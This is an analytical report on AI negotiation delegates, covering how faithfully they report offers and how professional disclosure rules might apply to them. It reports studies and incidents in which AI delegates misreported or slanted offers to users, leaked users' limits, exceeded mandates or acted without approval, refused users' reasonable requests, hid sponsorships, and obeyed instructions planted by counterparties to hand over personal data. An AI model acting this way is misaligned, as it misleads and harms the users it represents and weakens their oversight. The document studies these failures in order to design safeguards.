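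Consulting the user also improved the deals. Across all eight models, delegates with an active user got payouts 13.7% higher than those with only written instructions, while delegates with a passive user did no better than with instructions alone. The risk of a false report is therefore a weak reason to leave the user out.

### Requests to approve an offer nobody made

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) reported much lower figures for most models, largely because it measured something narrower. It tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on negotiating matters such as refunds, rent and medical bills. The counterparty made its offers by fixed rules, and a simple program played the user.

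Each delegate had a mandate with two thresholds. In one scenario, Ethan has a hospital bill of $5,450. His delegate may agree to pay up to $2,650 without asking him, must ask before agreeing to anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and must never go above $3,600.

The study measured a delegate's honesty towards its user by how often it asked the user to approve an amount that the counterparty had not offered. This happened in 0% to 27% of negotiations, depending on the model. Only gpt-oss-20b exceeded 7%. It also had far more trouble than the other models writing replies in the required format, which may have affected its results.

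If the hospital has offered $3,400 and the delegate asks Ethan to approve $3,000, the measure flags the request. The delegate may have misstated the offer, or it may be asking permission to propose $3,000. A careful delegate should ask for that permission, because a proposal binds Ethan if the hospital accepts it. Liu therefore treats these requests as warning signs rather than breaches.

The measure also misses many reporting failures. If the delegate correctly reports the $3,400 offer but falsely adds that the hospital will go no lower, nothing is flagged because the amount matches. A delegate that never consults Ethan scores a perfect 0%. An AI judge that reads both conversations, as in the study by Pan and colleagues, can catch many kinds of false statements and omissions, but it can also misread the conversations. Liu's check applies the same rule every time but covers only one kind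 of mismatch. The two studies also tested different models, so the gap between their figures is not evidence that open-weight models are more honest.

### Breaches that an accurate report can miss

A delegate can report the agreed price correctly and still have served its user badly. The 17 models in Liu's study reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% of these involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The share ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst.

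The most common breach in many models was telling the counterparty the user's limit. In a dispute over an internet bill, the company offered a credit of $140. The delegate asked for $165 but mentioned that the user needed at least $145, and the company settled at $145. A report that the company had agreed to $145, within the user's limit, would be true, but the user would not learn that the delegate had revealed that limit. A human representative might have to report the disclosure under the general duty to inform.

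Liu measured how much a user loses from such a disclosure, using a simple rule-based program that negotiated carefully. The program normally captured 70% of the gain available to the user above the limit, but it captured none when Liu added one sentence stating the limit. This is a worst case, because the scripted counterparty always exploits a disclosed limit, while AI counterparties often don't.

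Delegates also exceeded their mandates in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model, by making a deal they should have asked about first or sharing a document without the required approval. In scenarios where the user tightened the limit partway through, 13% of the agreements that followed met only the old limit. A human representative could make the same mistake, but these delegates had received the new instruction only a few messages earlier.

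Counterparties could also plant instructions in their messages. One claimed that an automated compliance check required the customer's passport number and home address, and the delegate supplied both. Models followed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. One model's rate ranged from 46% to 57% when Liu repeated the test, so small differences between models mean little.

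Some of these breaches are easier to prevent than others. Liu gave one model a software check that examined each binding step before the model took it. The check nearly eliminated unauthorised agreements, but the model disclosed confidential information about as often as before, because the check did not read the model's messages. A written checklist of fiduciary duties left the model's overall success rate unchanged at 30%.

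Stricter secrecy can also make a delegate refuse its own user's reasonable requests. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested whether 13 models could protect a user's secrets and still carry out such requests. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of tests, but three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing too much. In one type of failure, the delegate refuses to summarise a user's own notes because it treats them as confidential. An estate agent who refused to tell a seller about her own sale would plainly breach the duty to inform. The methods that Li and Shi tried either reduced leaks but increased refusals, or reduced refusals but increased leaks. Li works at Pine AI, a company that handles phone disputes for consumers.

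A delegate may also repeat a counterparty's lie. If a seller invents a rival buyer and the delegate passes this on as fact, its report matches the negotiation but still misleads the user. A transcript would not expose the error, because the false claim appears there too. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 changed its financial recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and claims of urgency, even though it had information about the users' need for ready cash.

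### Project Deal

Unlike the studies above, which used imaginary goods and simulated users, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings. It tested whether people noticed poor representation, not whether their delegates' reports were accurate. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100, told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their delegates then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

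The delegates did not consult their users during the negotiations or ask them to approve the deals. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Asking him a single question before the purchase would probably have prevented this.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but only one led to real exchanges. Employees did not learn which one it was, or how the versions differed, until the end. In two versions, each employee had an equal chance of being represented by Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or the weaker Haiku 4.5. Those with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus received $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with an average price of about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one version, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for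 $38 in another.

The researchers showed employees the results of all four versions without saying which models had represented them. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference could easily be due to chance, but 28 people are also too few to rule out a real preference.

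These employees had better information than most users would. They received an accurate list of their deals and could compare four outcomes, whereas a user normally sees one. Even so, many could not tell when they had the weaker delegate. The weaker model, Haiku 4.5, also misreported most often in the bargaining games, so the user of a weak delegate may get both a worse deal and a less accurate account of it. The volunteers worked for the company that made the models, and they were trading mostly cheap items. People might check the sale of a house more carefully.

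Anthropic has since run a follow-up called Project Swap, which also found that the quality of the model affected prices, according to Liu.

### Error and self-interest

The estate agent who hides a $400,000 offer so that he can sell to his own buyer earns an extra $9,500. The delegates in the bargaining games earned no commission. Pan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.03 between misreporting and the user's payout, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the result was not statistically significant. Delegates apparently did not mislead their users to get them better deals.

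Other evidence also points to error. Delegates sometimes misstated the negotiation to the counterparty, which had seen the same messages and could easily spot the mistake. One claimed the counterparty had raised its offer by $1,000, when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. With a user present, such mistakes occurred in 3.6% of runs. They were most common in Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, the two models that also misreported most often to their users, as one would expect if these models simply kept poor track of the offers.

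Errors can still favor one outcome. The invented deadline, the seller who supposedly would not lower the price and the $42 offer that the delegate never made all gave the user a reason to close the deal. An estate agent who wants a quick sale tends to slant reports the same way. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks could conceivably produce this slant without any commission. However, the researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. It would be more useful to count how many false reports made a deal look better than it was and how many made it look worse.

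The company that runs the delegate (the provider) could also have a financial interest in the outcome, for example if a seller pays it for each purchase. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), by Wu, Liu and colleagues, analysed how language models handle conflicts of interest, and Pan and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI systems leave out details that users need. The provider had nothing to gain from a particular deal in either Pan's games or Liu's scenarios. The low rates of some models in those tests are therefore weak evidence of how those models would report two offers if the provider earned more from the worse one.

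## What the professional rules have in common and where they differ

The rules for brokers, lawyers and real estate agents are all meant to get the facts about a deal to a principal who was not at the negotiation. They differ in what the representative must write down and in who can check it. The table compares the main rules and leaves out most state and local variations.

| | Trade confirmations (US) | Civil settlement offers (US) | Plea offers (US) | House offers (Realtors' code) | House offers (Britain) | Offer records (Ontario) |
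|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A trade | An offer from the other side | A formal offer from the prosecutor | Any offer until closing | Any offer, written or spoken | A written offer |
| Required content | Fixed list, including price, time and pay | The substance | The terms | The offer, presented objectively | Accurate details | A copy, or a summary without the price |
| Deadline | By completion of the trade | Promptly | Promptly, under professional rules | As quickly as possible | Promptly | None for telling the seller |
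| Form | Written | Any | Any, though some courts put it on the record | Any, with a written affirmation on request | Written | Written, kept for at least a year |
| Before the decision? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a report to the seller |
| Waiver | In some managed accounts | By advance instruction, even oral | By advance instruction, under professional rules | In writing only | In writing only | None for the record |
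| Independent record | Public trade data, clearing records | Opposing lawyer's letters | Prosecutor's letter, court transcript | Buyer's copy | Buyer's email or memory | Buyer's copy |
| Who can detect a breach | Examiners, customers who compare prices | Opposing lawyer | Prosecutor, judge | Rejected buyer and his broker | Rejected buyer | Regulator, often after a buyer asks |
| Sanction | Fine, suspension, expulsion | Damages, professional discipline | New chance at the offer or sentence | Association discipline | Warning, ban, compensation | Fine, jail for individuals |

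Only the securities rule has a long list of required contents, and only it applies after the principal has decided. A regulator can list the contents in advance because every finished trade has a price, a quantity and a time, whereas an offer can include almost anything, such as giving someone their job back or a promise to keep quiet.

The rules do not require a more formal waiver when more money is at stake. A client in a million-dollar lawsuit can waive the lawyer's reporting duty by phone, while a Realtor selling a small flat needs a written waiver.

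### Who holds the other record

Breaches mostly come to light when someone outside the relationship has a record of the dealings and a reason to bring it up. A rejected buyer has both, because he kept a copy of his offer and wants to know why he lost. An opposing lawyer in a civil case has a copy of the settlement offer but usually no reason to mention it. The carmaker in *Victorino* had a reason, because it could use the unreported offer against the lawyer for the class. Prosecutors have had a reason since *Frye* in 2012, because an unreported plea offer can now threaten a conviction.

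Madoff's fraud fits this explanation least well, because SEC staff had good reason to ask the Depository Trust Company for its figures but never did. Neither the depository nor Madoff's customers had both those figures and the customers' confirmations. Someone has to see both the record and the report, and comparing them routinely is safer than waiting for someone to become suspicious.

A rejected buyer also knows only what he offered, not what the seller heard. The Realtors' written affirmation provides part of the missing evidence.

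King, the mother in the Illinois malpractice case, learned of the rejected $1 million offer from her own lawyer. An overconfident lawyer may reveal such an offer himself, but a broker who hid one to make money probably won't.

### Lists and what they leave out

A fixed list makes some omissions easy to spot. If a confirmation must show the broker's commission and that line is blank, an inspector can see the problem without knowing anything about the trade. But a lawyer reporting the "substance" of an offer can leave out a term without leaving a visible gap in the report.

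Bond confirmations before 2018 are the hardest case for this argument. A confirmation could include everything the rule required and still omit the mark-up, which was often all the customer paid the dealer. FINRA's *Notice To Members 95-2* (1995) told firms that the SEC had deferred mark-up disclosure, so they could keep omitting it until 2018. A customer who saw a complete form may even have been less likely to ask about other charges.

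A list also does not help if the representative never produces the document. An investor who places an order expects a confirmation and may notice if none comes, but a seller does not know how many offers to expect, so she will not miss a form her agent never filled in. Ontario's count of offers partly addresses this, but the regulator gives the number to the buyer.

### Complaints from principals who never learn

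The principal usually has to start a malpractice suit, bar complaint or redress scheme claim, so these remedies are better at catching a late or clumsy report than an offer the representative concealed completely.

Principals sometimes find out about offers their agents didn't report, but not always in time to accept them. The Washington client heard from someone else about a $2,000 offer while he could still take it, but Frye was already in prison when he learned of his plea offers, too late to accept them.

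Regulators can inspect without waiting for a complaint, as Ontario's does in most of its inspections, but this helps only if they look beyond the representative's own files. An inspector would be more likely to find an unreported offer by phoning a few sellers and unsuccessful buyers than by reading every summary in the office.

Under the Realtors' code, a buyer's broker can base a complaint on an offer he knows he sent, but he has little to gain from it. NCJAR's *Ethics Complaint Package 2025* (2025), from a Realtors' association in New Jersey, warns that an ethics complaint brings no monetary award. The broker would spend time on a case that cannot recover his lost commission, against someone he may soon have to deal with again.

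### Compliance that nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have measured how often American lawyers fail to pass on settlement or plea offers, or how often real estate agents in the United States, Britain and Ontario fail to pass on offers on houses. The available figures count complaints, inspections and published court decisions, and none of them gives the share of offers that principals never heard about.

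Even the figures for trade confirmations do not measure what share are accurate. The SEC estimates how many confirmations firms send, and the bond studies measure what happened to prices after the mark-up rule. We therefore have no sound basis for ranking these professions by how honestly they report, or for saying that the stricter rules produce better compliance.

### How likely detection has to be

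The actual detection rate is unknown, but it is possible to work out how high it would need to be. Take the listing broker who gains $9,500 by hiding a $400,000 offer and selling to his own buyer for $390,000. If he cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, a penalty deters him when:

detection rate × penalty > $9,500

A $5,000 fine cannot deter him, because he would still be $4,500 ahead even if the regulator caught him every time. The threat of losing a licence worth $200,000 in future earnings will deter him if he expects to be caught more than 4.75% of the time ($9,500 ÷ $200,000), or about once in 21 attempts.

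Other penalties fall between these two. A court can order a disloyal agent to forfeit his commission, which in this example is $19,500.

| What the broker loses if caught | Detection rate needed to deter him |
|---|---|
| $5,000 fine | No rate is high enough |
| $5,000 fine and the $19,500 commission | Above 38.8% |
| Licence worth $30,000, because he is about to retire | Above 31.7% |
| Licence worth $200,000 | Above 4.75% |

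"Detection" here has to mean that the broker suffers the penalty. Suppose one hidden offer in five is discovered, a panel finds enough proof in half of those cases, and the regulator revokes the licence in a quarter of the proven ones. The broker loses his licence for only 2.5% of the offers he hides, too rarely to deter him. Harsher penalties can make the penalty even rarer, since a panel may want stronger proof before it ends a broker's career.

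The calculation leaves out reputation and conscience. A broker who depends on referrals could lose more from a damaged reputation than from a fine if people hear what he did. Many brokers would presumably not hide an offer even if they were certain to get away with it. Both factors make the required detection rate lower than the table suggests.

Weighing the penalty against the gain does not work for carelessness. Frye's lawyer had no apparent reason to let the prosecutor's offers expire, so there was no gain for a penalty to outweigh. The threat of a penalty might have persuaded him to keep better track of dates, but a court hearing before the deadline would have been more reliable.

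### Whether discipline changes conduct

Many American financial advisers stay in the industry after they are caught in misconduct. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. In an earlier version of the paper, based on data from 2005 to 2015, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) reported that 44% of those who lost their jobs found new ones in financial services.

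These figures imply that only about 28% of advisers who committed misconduct lost their job and did not return to the industry. If a listing broker who was caught lost his $200,000 career only 28% of the time, the detection rate needed to deter him would rise from 4.75% to about 17%. This is a rough estimate, since estate agents may fare differently from financial advisers. But it shows how much the calculation depends on the penalty being permanent.

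About a third of the advisers with misconduct records were repeat offenders, and the earlier version found that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. This does not prove that discipline fails, because the records leave out advisers deterred by the threat of discipline, and those who offended may have been the most likely to do so again whatever their employers did. The records also cover many kinds of misconduct, so they provide little evidence about false reports to clients.

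A study of Florida lawyers comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity. Since 2007 the state has posted disciplinary records on lawyers' official online profiles and automatically removed them after ten years. Rozema (2025), in *Hiding Lawyer Misconduct*, found that lawyers whose records had been removed were ten times as likely to offend afterwards as lawyers with clean records. But removing the records had no effect on whether the lawyers reoffended. The policy also never hid the records of the worst offenders, because 35% of disciplined lawyers had been disbarred before their records were due for removal.

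So leaving an old record online does not seem to restrain the lawyer it describes. It could still discourage other lawyers from misconduct, as Rozema acknowledges in a passage quoted in the ABA Journal's *Expunging attorney discipline records could come with risks, according to new paper*. He adds that publicity may protect sophisticated clients, who check a lawyer's record before hiring, but push disciplined lawyers towards more vulnerable clients.

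Rozema (2024), in *Professional Discipline and the Labor Market*, found some evidence of such a shift by matching employment data on 672,000 lawyers in 2012 and 2020 with public disciplinary measures since 1990. Disciplined lawyers were more likely than similar colleagues to end up in firms with little oversight and in practice areas with unsophisticated clients. Those clients are probably also the least likely to ask the other side for its letters, so discipline short of disbarment may move a lawyer into work where another unreported offer would be harder to detect.

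### Whether disclosing a conflict improves advice

Several of the professional rules require a representative to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a broker being paid for order flow or a real estate agent working for both buyer and seller. Disclosure could make the representative more careful, or it could make them feel free to push their own interest because they have warned the client.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. According to Cain's dissertation, 147 students played either advisers or estimators. The advisers examined each jar closely and knew it contained between $10 and $30. The estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when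 it was too high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers earned more from high estimates learned how their adviser was paid.

| | Paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Excess over adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
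| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when the conflict was disclosed. The researchers suggest that the warning eased the advisers' guilt, and that the advisers also exaggerated to offset the scepticism they expected. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, which had risen by $4.

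The harm to estimators is less clear than the effect on advisers. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the average estimate made with disclosure was almost exactly right. This was partly luck, because the students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice raised their estimates. Individual guesses were further off with disclosure than without it, and estimators earned $1.25 a round instead of $1.59. The difference in earnings was just short of conventional statistical significance.

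A second experiment replaced the jars with real houses near the campus, whose sale prices the estimators had to guess. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, again concluded that disclosure could make advisers' advice more biased. FORRT's entry on the paper in an online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and counts it as successful. Sah also found the effect on advisers, but little or no sign that disclosure changed how high or accurate the recipients' estimates were.

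In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) reports that disclosing a conflict of interest reduced bias among advisers who thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it among those who thought the norm was to look after themselves. If that is right, the same disclosure could reduce bias in one brokerage and increase it in another, depending on what the managers reward.

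Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, offer a different explanation for the favourable results. They argue that bad advice in those experiments was unrealistically easy to identify as a lie. One study gave advisers such a narrow range of possible values that any advice outside it had to be deliberate. In another, as soon as the investor asked for sanctions, the system automatically punished an adviser who had lied. Doctors and stock analysts, by contrast, can usually say, often truthfully, that they believed their advice.

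This objection matters less for reports of offers than for advice about them. If a broker denies that a $400,000 offer arrived, the buyer's email can prove the broker wrong. Whether the buyer seemed reliable is a matter of opinion, so the broker can exaggerate as freely as the advisers with the coin jars. Disclosing a conflict may therefore protect a seller better from a hidden offer than from a slanted description, provided that someone can produce the email.

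Reputation might partly replace disclosure rules. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report another coin-jar experiment and suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when agents compete for clients. But competition rewards honesty only if clients can recognise it. A seller who never hears of a better offer, for example, may still recommend her agent to friends.

Clients can also find a disclosure hard to act on. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. When advisers earned a reward only if the other person picked the worse lottery, most recommended it. Without disclosure, 52% of people followed the biased advice. When the adviser told them about the reward, 81% did. They trusted the advice less, but followed it because they did not want to deprive the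 adviser of the reward.

The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. In a further test, 84% of participants followed the biased advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, but only 52% did when a third party disclosed it. Likewise, a seller might find it easier to question her agent's own buyer if a regulator told her about the conflict by letter than if the agent told her in person.

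People do not always react to a disclosure letter, however. In a field experiment with about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital in Ohio, some patients received a letter before their appointment saying that their doctor had financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more. Afterwards 57% knew about the ties, but the letter had no significant effect on trust in the doctor or on missed and cancelled appointments. The results Sah reports do not show whether the doctors changed their advice. She notes that patients find it hard to look for another doctor when they are ill. Bond customers can change dealers more easily, which may be why a line on a confirmation lowered mark-ups a little.

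## Which features would carry over to AI delegates

A lawyer or broker who uses AI still has to report to the client, but a consumer's own AI delegate has no licence to lose, and its provider usually promises little about the accuracy of its reports. The written parts of the professional rules would mostly carry over to such delegates, often at lower cost. The parts that rely on fear of punishment can work only if they apply to the provider.

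### Lawyers and brokers who use AI

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the existing rules of conduct to generative AI. Whether a lawyer must tell a client about using generative AI depends on the "facts of each case", according to JD Supra's *ABA Addresses Lawyer Generative AI Use*. 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* gives two examples of when Rule 1.4 requires disclosure: when AI use affects whether the fee is reasonable, and when it informs important decisions in the case.

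A lawyer's duty to pass on settlement offers applies whether a person or an AI handles the email. If a law firm's AI assistant files a $60,000 settlement offer as junk, the lawyer is still responsible for telling the client about it.

Brokers are in a similar position. FINRA calls its rules technology-neutral and holds firms responsible for following them when they use generative AI, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). DLA Piper (2025) quotes FINRA's warning that such tools can affect a firm's duties on "supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing". FINRA also urges firms to log prompts and outputs, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. Rule 10b-10 makes no exception for trades that software arranges, so the customer should still get a confirmation.

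### A consumer's own delegate

A woman who sends her own AI delegate to buy a used car has no professional to complain about. American agency law treats the software as her tool, so a duty to report would have to fall on a company behind it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that a court could treat the provider as the customer's legal agent. In the Stanford policy brief *Designing Loyalty* (2026), Genasci Smith, Wu and King consider this unlikely because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly.

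AI providers have mostly avoided taking on duties such as loyalty or disclosure. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found none in which the provider accepted such duties. The terms left most of the risk with the user through accuracy warnings, warranty disclaimers and limits on liability. But companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because this helps protect attorney-client privilege. Providers therefore seem able to accept such duties when their customers need them to.

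The law on automated contracts mainly concerns whether a deal is binding, and includes few rules on what a user must be told about it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, sometimes lets a person undo a mistaken transaction if the system gave her no chance to confirm or correct it. Greenwood treats this as a minimum standard that providers generally cannot contract out of. But the rule covers an individual's own error in dealing with someone else's automated system, so it may not help a user whose delegate made the mistake. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

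Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on AI agents. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that the draft would also ban delegates from benefiting the provider "to the detriment of the user". The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, but the AI cases that Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss concerned exaggerated advertising.

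### The case against treating delegates as legal agents

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot reliably fulfil the duty to disclose, because the duty assumes a representative who is aware of what it knows and why it acted. They cite research in which language models expressed high confidence in wrong answers. In another experiment, the position of the correct option in earlier examples influenced the models' answers, but the models' plausible explanations never mentioned it. Models are also poor at predicting what their work will cost. The amount of text a model processed, which largely determines the price, varied by up to 30 times between runs of the same coding task.

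These are good reasons to distrust a delegate's explanation of why it chose one car over another, but they matter less for reporting offers. If a dealer offers a car for $11,200, the figure is in the messages, and ordinary software can copy it without anyone needing to understand the model. People can also be unreliable about their own motives, and trade confirmations give prices and times, not the broker's reasons.

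Cheong and colleagues also argue that liability cannot deter software, which has no income, reputation or freedom to lose. Suing the companies behind it is difficult because one may train the model, another host it and a third build the product. An outsider may be unable to tell which company caused a false report. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of employment, but courts define that scope around human failings. Drunkenness during working hours can fall within the scope for seamen but not for truck drivers, and it is unclear what the equivalent failing would be for an AI delegate.

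Deterrence matters less for mistakes, which seem to explain much of the misreporting in the bargaining games. Better-designed reports could prevent many of these mistakes without penalties. Self-dealing would mainly benefit the provider, which penalties could deter because it has income and a reputation to lose.

### Putting the duty on the provider

Genasci Smith and colleagues would make the companies that develop and deploy delegates legally responsible for loyalty to users. These companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the delegate, avoid steering users towards their own or their partners' products when that would harm the users, and get users' consent before certain high-stakes actions. They would also need consent to use a user's data for anything other than carrying out that user's instructions. The duty would cover only the tasks a user delegates,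 and would start in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance, so it might not cover car purchases at first.

Greenwood prefers a contract in which the provider promises specific, testable behaviour. He gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a set of contractual duties and tried it on 47 scenarios. An AI judge passed 33 of the model's 40 responses to consumer scenarios and all seven of its responses to business ones. When the model failed, it had often refused a purchase that the user had authorised.

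The model also passed every check on whether it had offered a chance to confirm or correct the transaction, but a response could pass by including a phrase such as "Would you like me to proceed?", even if it misdescribed the car. Only three scenarios tested a real conflict over commission. The experiment shows that contractual duties can be turned into tests, but these tests were so easy that passing them does not show that a delegate's reports are accurate.

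Other proposals adapt agency law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) treats agency law as a list of harms that engineers should design delegates to avoid, and proposes training models to be loyal as well as helpful, honest and harmless. *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that developers are "shadow principals" with a persistent and partly hidden influence over a delegate that supposedly acts for its user. Lee thinks existing agency law handles this badly but can be adapted. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) includes platforms and advertisers among the shadow principals.

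Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail when AI systems make many fast decisions that are hard to interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make delegates' actions visible and assign liability for them.

These approaches could work together. A statute could name the responsible company, a contract could set out its promises, and tests could check whether the company keeps them. They do not specify what a report on a negotiation should contain, and the professional rules offer more guidance on that.

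### A used car reported in two ways

Suppose the woman tells her delegate to spend no more than $11,500, including fees, and to get her approval before buying. A dealer asks $12,400 for a car, and the delegate offers $10,800. The dealer replies that she can have it for $11,600 with a six-month warranty or $11,200 without one, plus a $350 document fee either way. He falsely claims that another buyer is coming on Friday. The delegate offers $11,000 without a warranty and mentions her limit. The dealer refuses, but keeps the $11,200 offer open until 6 pm on Thursday. The delegate never looks at a similar car that another dealer is selling for $10,700.

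The delegate then writes to her that it has negotiated the price down from $12,400 to $11,200 with a six-month warranty. It adds that the dealer will not go lower and that another buyer is coming on Friday. She approves, thinking she is $300 under her limit. In fact she will pay $11,550 for a car with no warranty. The dealer's paperwork is correct, so she will probably have to honour the deal.

Now suppose the provider's software had sent her a confirmation filled in from the log of the negotiation.

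| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Price | $11,200 |
| Fees | $350 |
| Total | $11,550 |
| Your limit | $11,500 (over by $50) |
| Warranty | None |
| Offer expires | Thursday, 6 pm |
| Dealer's other offers | $12,400; $11,600 plus fee, with a six-month warranty |
| Your delegate's offers | $10,800; $11,000 |
| Dealer's payment to the provider | $150 |

She can now see that the warranty is missing and would cost another $400. She could pay for it or tell the delegate to ask the dealer to drop the fee. Some problems do not show up on the form, though.

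| Problem | Does the form catch it? |
|---|---|
| The report included a warranty that was not part of the offer | Yes |
| The report left out the fee, which took the total over her limit | Yes |
| The report left out the option with a warranty | Yes |
| The dealer never said he would go no lower | No, though she can see that the last two offers were only $200 apart |
| The other buyer does not exist | No |
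| The delegate revealed her limit | No |
| The delegate overlooked a cheaper car | No |

Fixed fields make gaps easy to spot, whether a person or an AI fills in the form. In software, code can also copy the dealer's figures directly into the fields. That advantage is lost if the language model fills in the form from memory. A model that confused the two offers in its message could make the same mistake in the warranty field, where the error would look more official.

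Copying is easy if the dealer sends the price, fee and warranty as separate fields. If he writes ordinary sentences, a model has to extract the terms and may misread them. In that case, the form could show his words beside each entry so the buyer can compare them. The form also needs space for terms that fit no field, such as a promise to replace the tyres.

Many users will read a friendly message from the delegate and skip the form. The provider could therefore put the approval button directly below the form and leave the message off that screen. The form could also show what the delegate's work has cost so far, which the provider's billing system can measure even if the model is bad at predicting it.

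### Approval before commitment

Nothing physically stops a lawyer from rejecting a settlement offer before he tells his client about it, but software can block an AI delegate from acting before its user approves. For example, a payment system can hold the buyer's money until she approves the exact terms on the form. A similar check worked well in Liu's tests.

Just telling a delegate to ask first is less reliable. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe an AI security researcher at Meta who told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported that it deleted emails anyway. Desai and Riedl recount that OpenAI's Operator was supposed to ask before taking significant or irreversible actions, but bought a journalist a dozen eggs without asking, for $31.43 including tax and delivery. The credit card company notified the journalist of the purchase.

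Desai and Riedl also suggest that a delegate explain what it is about to do before any step it cannot undo. Suppose a user asks for urgent overnight delivery and names no price limit. The delegate could say that it plans to pay $150 because the delivery is urgent, and the user could then set a limit. The user can correct the plan even if the stated reason is not what drove the model's choice.

The main drawback is delay. If the dealer's offer expires at 6 pm and the buyer is on a plane until 8 pm, she loses the car. She could avoid this by authorising some purchases in advance.

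### Written limits and waivers

Instructions to a delegate are usually in writing already, so a written waiver takes little extra work. Greenwood's design keeps the user's spending limits, approved sellers and preferences in a separate file. Code can compare a total of $11,550 with a limit of $11,500 without interpreting either. If the provider also keeps dated versions of the file, both sides can check what the user authorised, whereas King and Lowrey had to argue about a phone call.

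A limit on what the delegate may buy should not automatically limit what it reports. If the software hid every offer above $11,500, the woman would never hear about the car with the warranty, though she might pay more for it. A good real estate agent would probably mention such an offer, but software would apply the limit literally. The safer default is to report offers outside the limit unless the user separately says not to.

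Providers could also use waivers to escape the duty. A Realtor's waiver covers offers on one property, whereas a provider could put a permanent waiver covering every purchase into terms of service that few people read. A rule for delegates could require a separate waiver, with an expiry date, for each kind of purchase.

### Rejected offers

If a real estate agent hides an offer, the seller may learn of it only through the rejected buyer. An AI delegate's log should contain every offer it received, and software can list them with almost no effort. The provider would have to alter the log or the reporting form to hide one.

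A delegate might contact 200 dealers in an hour, and few users would read 200 offers. The form could show the number of offers received and the three cheapest, with the rest available on request, as some details of a trade confirmation are. The user should be able to choose the ranking, because a provider that controls it could rank a good offer 40th.

Even a full list of offers includes only those the delegate saw. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a delegate that finds the same item at $450 and $425 and chooses the $450 one because the delegate's company has a deal with that seller. A list of offers would expose this. But if the company's search tool removed the $425 offer before the delegate saw the results, the list would be accurate and the user would still miss the cheaper offer. Someone would have to run the same search elsewhere to detect this.

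### Who pays the provider

There is already some evidence that hidden payments could distort a delegate's advice. Cheong and colleagues report that *Ads in AI Chatbots?* tested 23 language models and found that most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Desai and Riedl cite Daydream, an AI shopping service that receives a 20% commission.

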